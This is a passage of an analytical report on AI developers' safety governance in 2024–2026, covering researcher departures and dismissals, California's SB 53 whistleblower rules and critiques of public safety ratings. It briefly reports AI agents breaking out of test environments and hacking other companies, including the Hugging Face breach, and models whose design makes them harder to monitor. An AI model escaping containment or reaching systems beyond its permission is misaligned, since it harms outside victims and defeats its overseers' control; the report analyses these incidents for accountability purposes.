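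A threat like this deters criticism even if the company never carries it out, so the public record before May 2024 probably understates how many people left unhappy. Competitive pressure doesn't justify the clause, because dropping it would not have slowed OpenAI's research.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about dangers at their companies. The signatories wanted companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, set up anonymous channels to the board and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* covers the letter and the aftermath of the exit agreements.

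### Research and safety under one executive

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says his departure followed a reorganisation to bring research and safety closer together. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job, at first temporarily, and reports to Glaese.

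In a memo explaining the change, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He thanked Heidecke publicly and said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the break-up of the Preparedness team in similar terms, promising "deeper integration" of research, safety and security, according to CTech.

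OpenAI gave much the same explanation when its head of ethics, Bakalar, left after less than a year. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). Bakalar had told a conference nearly the same thing, that no one person should be the moral centre of an AI developer, so the explanation may have been more than an excuse for not replacing somebody.

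A merger has a weakness, because it makes one executive responsible for both the research schedule and the safety work. If the two conflict, Glaese can decide between them without anyone more senior hearing both sides, whereas a separate head of safety of equal rank could take the dispute to the chief executive. The problem is worse at Meta, where Alexandr Wang both builds and approves the models. Glaese at least came from alignment research, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds less than three months after the merger, so the new arrangement can stop a product.

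News of Heidecke's departure came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Nothing suggests the reshuffle caused the breach, but people are more likely to lose track of a warning while their managers are changing.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 29 September 2026, Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of the industry, argues that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for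 doing so.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The researchers gave their own account in posts on X and in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

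| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
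| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about his work. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra's design might make it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues said the article had damaged their own attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board memo, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

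OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissals that it can't fully explain in public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, and OpenAI had promised to tighten its security after the summer's breaches. The researchers also haven't seen everything the investigators saw. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, so product executives apparently didn't remove him as a nuisance without the safety team's knowledge.

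OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was making up some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August, without revealing what the three had shared. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had disclosed too little, because whether such a damaging step was justified depends on the type of information involved (quoted in 凤凰网).

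Whoever is right, OpenAI lost people it needed. Korbak had been investigating why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to stop the problem from getting worse. The dismissals may also affect colleagues who did nothing wrong. Safety researchers who have to guess what the company forbids will probably stop calling METR, even if the rules would allow it.

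OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety preparations for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI disputed his account. The company therefore had well over two years to spell out what safety staff may send to outsiders, yet in 2026 two experienced researchers still believed they were following the rules.

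A third case came in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

### Robinson's essay and Coxon's resignation

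David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, two days after news of the dismissals. He had spent three and a half years at the company, led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework*, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI objected to its habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as models become more capable. Unlike most critics of OpenAI, he did not think better rules would be enough. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at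 OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The quotation comes from TechCrunch, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

The remark about colleagues is the most useful part, because it concerns a problem that a company's leaders could fix without slowing down. Hiring 20 people from aviation and nuclear power would be a trivial expense for OpenAI. Much of what they know might not apply to AI, but those industries have spent decades learning to avoid some of the mistakes made before the Hugging Face breach, such as a poor handover between shifts.

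Robinson admitted that he perhaps should have stayed to fight for changes, but said he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider any. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its test environments, real-time monitoring and work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had paused training and held back models that summer, but Pusateri's reply didn't address Robinson's complaint that the company changes course only after something has failed.

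Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining rather than on a safety team. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

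Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with part of the warning, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

His resignation fits the view that competition matters more than leaders, since he had worked under both Altman and Amodei and condemned both companies in the same sentence. But he thought only that neither company was careful enough, and one could still be considerably more careful than the other.

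### Why departures are hard to interpret

Reports of resignations usually give the number of people who left, which means little without the size of their team.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in January | 200 | 10 |
| Safety staff who left that year | 20 | 4 |
| Departure rate | 10% | 40% |
| Departure rate in the rest of the company | 12% | 15% |

B lost safety staff at more than twice its usual rate, while A's safety staff left slightly less often than its other staff. But A had five times as many departures as B, so journalists would find five times as many people to interview.

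Even B's figures could be bad luck. If each of its ten researchers had the company's usual 15% chance of leaving, four or more would leave in about 5% of years. Among five such teams over four years, there would be a 64% chance of this happening at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Colleagues who like each other also tend to leave together, so clusters are more common than calculated here.

OpenAI's safety staff departures in 2024 are much harder to attribute to chance, because around half of a larger group left within months. The 2026 departures are harder to judge without knowing the size of the teams.

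Some published figures partly show what developers spend on safety, but not how large their safety teams are. OpenAI has estimated its monitoring overhead. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also spends over $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' old records, though some of that spending makes up for too little monitoring earlier. Anthropic has counted the employees it moved to safety and security, but those transfers include work on reliability. For the other developers, the Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications is a very rough guide to scale. A developer with almost no safety staff will also have almost no safety resignations, so a lack of resignations can be a bad sign.

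People also leave for different reasons. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. News stories grouped these departures together, but only Sharma worked on safety, and his letter didn't accuse Anthropic of anything specific.

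Some readers of Robinson's essay suggested that people who quit for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they had already sold. Kokotajlo and Coxon were prepared to lose their equity, which is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

Employees who stay rarely explain why, so the public hears mostly from those who leave. A researcher who thinks the company is handling safety reasonably well has little reason to write an essay about it. Some who stayed have spoken publicly, including Hubinger and the 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

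Lawfare gives the best argument for taking the departures of 2024 seriously. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for researchers as worried about AI as Sutskever and Leike to do something about it, so they would hardly have left unless they had lost confidence in its leaders. Leike then went to a direct competitor to do similar work, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI's leaders more than to the industry. His complaint was specific enough to check against records of who got which chips. Outsiders can learn much more from a resignation letter that gives a date, a decision or a number than from one that expresses general alarm.

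### What California protects

California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. The protection also depends on whom they tell.

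| Who receives the information | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

A developer may not retaliate against a protected employee or use a contract to stop them from reporting. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, which is hard to do without giving its reasons.

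Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni would therefore have little protection if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told outsiders. They would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI was really punishing them for raising a danger internally, but their letter doesn't claim that.

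Bullock has a point, because a company can't run a security programme if employees may send its secrets to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. A narrower rule could still protect staff who share information with an evaluator the company has invited. Without such a rule, a developer can admit outside reviewers and later decide that an employee was too helpful to them.

Coxon falls outside the law both because he worked on pretraining and because he took his warning to the public. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. The law can protect warnings to executives, but the employees might still have struggled to show that they had feared a catastrophe on the scale it requires.

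Another part of the law may be more useful to people in their position. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two employees had used that channel instead of email, OpenAI's directors should have learned of the problem within three months, whatever the executives thought of it.

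## Public ratings of developers' governance

Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer's channel for reporting dangers works, but they can read its written policy. The Future of Life Institute reads these policies twice a year for its AI Safety Index, which grades leading AI companies on many kinds of safety practice. If the grades predicted how companies behave, a regulator or job applicant could rely on them instead of studying each company.

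### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and covers nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is governance and accountability. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

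Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domains for an overall score. It seems to round down when it converts scores back to letters, so the numbers are a better guide than the letters. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C rather than a C+, which starts at 2.3.

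| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

"Governance" has a narrow meaning here. Only one of its four indicators concerns a company's legal structure. The other three are about whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. (Who decides on releases comes under a different domain, safety frameworks.)

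Reviewers also had little evidence on legal structure. For Google DeepMind and Meta, they got a single line identifying a for-profit company, with no mention of the founders' votes. For Anthropic, they got a summer 2025 text about a trust that would eventually choose most of the board. By June 2026, the trust's appointees had gained a majority and then lost it.

### The whistleblowing scores

The institute judged the quality of the policies by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10. It took most of the features from international whistleblowing standards and added some about AI. A company's overall score is the average of its five category averages.

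| Category | Features | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality control | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The leading companies do well on what employees can report and how, but much worse on what happens after a report. None of the nine companies scored above zero on measuring whether its system works, which would mean tracking how reports ended, how long investigations took and whether anyone retaliated. None scored above zero on monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation either. Without such figures, a board can't tell whether its company has few problems or employees are afraid to report them. Asking for these figures isn't unreasonable,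 since Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

The differences among the top three companies mean very little. Only 0.3 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI, and a full 10 points on one AI provision adds 10 / 4 / 5 = 0.5 to the overall score. The same 10 points on one reporting channel adds 10 / 8 / 5 = 0.25, because the categories contain different numbers of items. The institute also seems to have miscalculated Google's average for the four AI provisions, giving it as 9 although Google received 10 on each. Correcting this would raise Google to about 5.8 overall, ahead of Anthropic.

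### How missing information becomes a zero

When the institute found no information about a feature, it gave the company 0. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, so it scored 0 on all 29 features. xAI didn't answer this edition's survey, so the institute used its answers from the previous one. Google has no public whistleblowing policy and got its score of 5.6 largely by describing its rules in the survey. If Google had ignored the survey, its score would have been far lower, even though its employees would have had the same protection.

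Anthropic and Meta both scored 0 on whether they tell employees within three months what came of their reports, even though California's Senate Bill 53 entitles some of their employees to monthly updates after they anonymously report certain dangers. Full marks on this feature would raise Anthropic's overall score by 0.4.

Lack of disclosure can also lead to odd rankings in the governance grades. Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, and the reviewers counted this as retaliation against a whistleblower. Alibaba still got a D- because it has a code of ethics with some reporting rules, while Z.ai, which has no known case of retaliation, got an F.

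Scoring this way has some merit because it gives companies a reason to publish their policies, and a company with good rules has little to lose by doing so. But it makes the score measure openness as much as protection. Marking a feature "unknown" would be more accurate, and the institute could still penalise secrecy under its existing separate indicator.

### A rating of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. To reduce the role of personal judgement, they divided the assessment into 65 narrow criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%. A definite commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

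The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Governance covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. Culture consists of "tone from the top" (leaders' stated commitment to managing risk), risk culture (whether staff think about risk in their daily work) and speak-up culture.

Google DeepMind's 12% for culture shows how a score comes about. Its framework got 10% for tone from the top, since it mentions Google's existing safety practices but contains little commitment from leaders. It got 25% for risk culture and 0% for speak-up culture, because it doesn't mention whistleblowing. The three count equally:

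culture = (10 + 25 + 0) / 3 = 11.7, or about 12%.

Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, and governance makes up 25% of the total score, so culture accounts for only 2.5% of a company's total. If Google DeepMind had scored 100% for culture, its total would have risen from 20% to about 22%.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 63% | 90% |
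| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 58% | 75% |

The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the 2025 version of its policy, so it includes credit for the pause commitment that the company has since dropped.

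Stelling and colleagues use the term "peer ceiling" for the score a company would get if it copied the best framework on every criterion. That company would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the actual median is 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance promises a great deal by borrowing from each other.

### Promises and practice

xAI's 58% for culture is hard to believe. It got half marks for tone from the top partly because its framework states that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", and half marks for risk culture because it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. In July 2025 xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised to share its test results.

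Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contain, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it promises. Their whistleblowing scores show how much the choice of document matters. They scored xAI very highly and gave Google DeepMind zero, whereas the institute gave xAI 1.0 out of 10 and Google 5.6. The correlation between the two rankings of the five developers is only 0.2, mainly because xAI put its promise to whistleblowers in its safety framework and Google keeps its rules elsewhere. Neither score measures whether an engineer at either company would dare to report a problem.

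Both ratings mostly measure formal authority. OpenAI got 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, and the score doesn't depend on whether the committee has ever blocked a release. The institute also considers some conduct, but relies heavily on what reaches the press. Its evidence on Google DeepMind's reporting culture includes the cases of a Google sales employee who lost her whistleblowing claim at a tribunal and a former Google Cloud director who sued after reporting his supervisor. Neither case was about AI safety. Google has so many employees and gets so much press coverage that such cases will appear whatever its AI laboratory is like. The institute also counts safety-related departures, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the team.

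Rating documents is still useful. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, so it matters whether a sentence contains "will" or "may". Careful scoring can also show when a company quietly weakens its commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and stopped promising that outsiders would test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for this. But fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, while ratings encourage them to be precise.

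### The reviewers' discretion and the institute's views

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides what matters most. Reviewers who agree about all the evidence can therefore give different grades. Suppose, using invented scores, that a company deserves 3.3 for its legal structure, 3.0 for publishing its whistleblowing policy, 2.0 for the policy's quality and 1.0 for how it has treated whistleblowers. A reviewer who weights these equally gives the company 2.3, or a C+. One who puts 70% of the weight on legal structure and 10% on each of the others gives it 2.9, nearly a B. One who puts 70% on the treatment of whistleblowers and 10% on each of the others gives it 1.5, between a D+ and a C-.

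Anthropic scored a full letter grade higher than OpenAI on governance, although their whistleblowing policies scored almost the same. The gap must come from legal structure, OpenAI's record with its staff, or the weights given to each factor, and readers can't tell which. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so Anthropic's B could be a unanimous B or the average of an A and a C.

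Averaging can also hide a major change. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition and 2.66 a year later. In between, the company withdrew its pause commitment, one of the most important changes in any developer's policy that year. A reviewer thought the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the institute changed some indicators and added a reviewer between the two editions.

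The institute does advocacy as well as rating companies. It wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on them, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until people can control it and the public supports it. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed this statement and whether it answered the institute's survey.

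Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants proof that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. No developer is close to meeting that standard.

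Reviewers with such high standards probably lower every company's grade more than they change the order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the headline that no company scored above a C+. Stelling and colleagues ranked the five developers in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind were swapped. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when preparing its own section on safety frameworks.

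Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the ranking method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. This may be a fair complaint about some of the safety tests, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no public whistleblowing policy or why it ignored the survey.

### Grades and the breaches of 2026

Soon after the index came out, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were found to have hacked other companies during tests (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Meta and Google later confirmed breaches too. These four companies had the highest grades in the index, both overall and for governance. The probability of picking these four at random from the nine companies is 1 in 126.

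It would be a mistake to conclude that good governance causes breaches. The likeliest explanation is capability. A weak model left in a badly sealed test environment does nothing interesting, because it can't find the gap or use it. The companies with the best models also tend to run more hacking tests, since they have more to test for. As a rough model:

breaches = test runs × share where the model could break out × share of those the safeguards miss

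A careless developer can have fewer breaches than a well-governed one if its models are weaker and it runs fewer tests. In another example with invented numbers, the well-governed developer runs 100,000 tests, its models could break out in 1% of them, and its safeguards miss 2% of those cases, which gives 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20 breaches. The careless developer runs 10,000 tests, its models could break out in 0.1% of them, and its safeguards miss 20% of those cases, which gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2 breaches.

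Capability confounds the relationship between grades and outcomes because it affects both. Rich companies with leading models can afford safety teams and long policy documents, which raise their grades, and their models are also the ones able to carry out attacks. The four companies also used the same supplier, whose mistake caused many of the breaches, and some searched their records much more thoroughly than others.

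Adjusting for capability makes the comparison fairer to leaders, but it doesn't make the public safer. The careful developer's 20 breaches still harm people despite its low failure rate, and its leaders chose to build stronger models. To get down to two breaches, they would have to cut the share their safeguards miss from 2% to 0.2%. A developer at the frontier therefore needs far better governance than its competitors to be equally safe.

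The flood of sexualised images from xAI's chatbot is a better test of the index, because that failure had little to do with advanced capabilities. xAI's grade did not predict it. The institute's previous edition, published on 2 December 2025, placed xAI fourth of eight companies, two places above Meta. The images appeared about a month later. In the next edition, the institute cited them and dropped xAI to seventh of nine.

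The grades for information sharing were a slightly better guide to how quickly developers disclosed breaches. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B+, and disclosed its first breaches within six days of finding them. But Google DeepMind's B- was well above Meta's D+, yet Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after learning of its breaches, much longer than Meta.

Other raters test the models themselves. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards on an Anthropic and an OpenAI model withstood attacks that broke those on an xAI and a Google model. A newer tracker, described in Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), covers how models behave as agents. Such tests measure a product better than any policy document does, but they can't show what managers allow inside the company. The OpenAI model that passed FAR.AI's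 test, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the Hugging Face breach earlier that month, in an evaluation that OpenAI ran without the usual safeguards.

### What a better rating would measure

To predict conduct, a rating would need a record of what leaders did when safety required sacrifices. For every major release and training run, raters would want to know whether safety staff recommended a delay, what the chief executive decided, and how long any delay lasted. A company with no recorded disagreements shouldn't get full marks, since its staff may have stopped objecting.

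Raters would also want to know how much time passes between an employee first noticing dangerous behaviour and somebody with the power to stop the work hearing about it. In the Hugging Face case this delay would have been several weeks, which would have looked bad even if no agent had ever reached another company. Raters could also measure the delay for small incidents, which happen far more often than disasters.

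Staff surveys are another good candidate. In its notes on best practice, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. In the study of American nuclear plants, answers to similar questions were related to plant performance, but not strongly. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and report safety staff's answers separately, because the concerns of a few dozen researchers would otherwise be hidden by the answers of thousands of satisfied employees in jobs such as sales.

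Ratings should also include incidents, but only alongside the number of tests a company ran, what its models could do and how many of its records it searched.

Most of this information is confidential, so somebody independent has to check it, which may soon be easier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on what the auditors may examine. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor with that mandate could confirm that a meeting had taken place without assessing whether the decision made there was sensible.

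Finally, raters could test their own judgment by publishing forecasts with each edition and reporting six months later how accurate the forecasts were. They could estimate, for example, the probability that each company will warn the victim within three days of discovering its next breach. With only nine companies, it would take several years to distinguish skill from luck.
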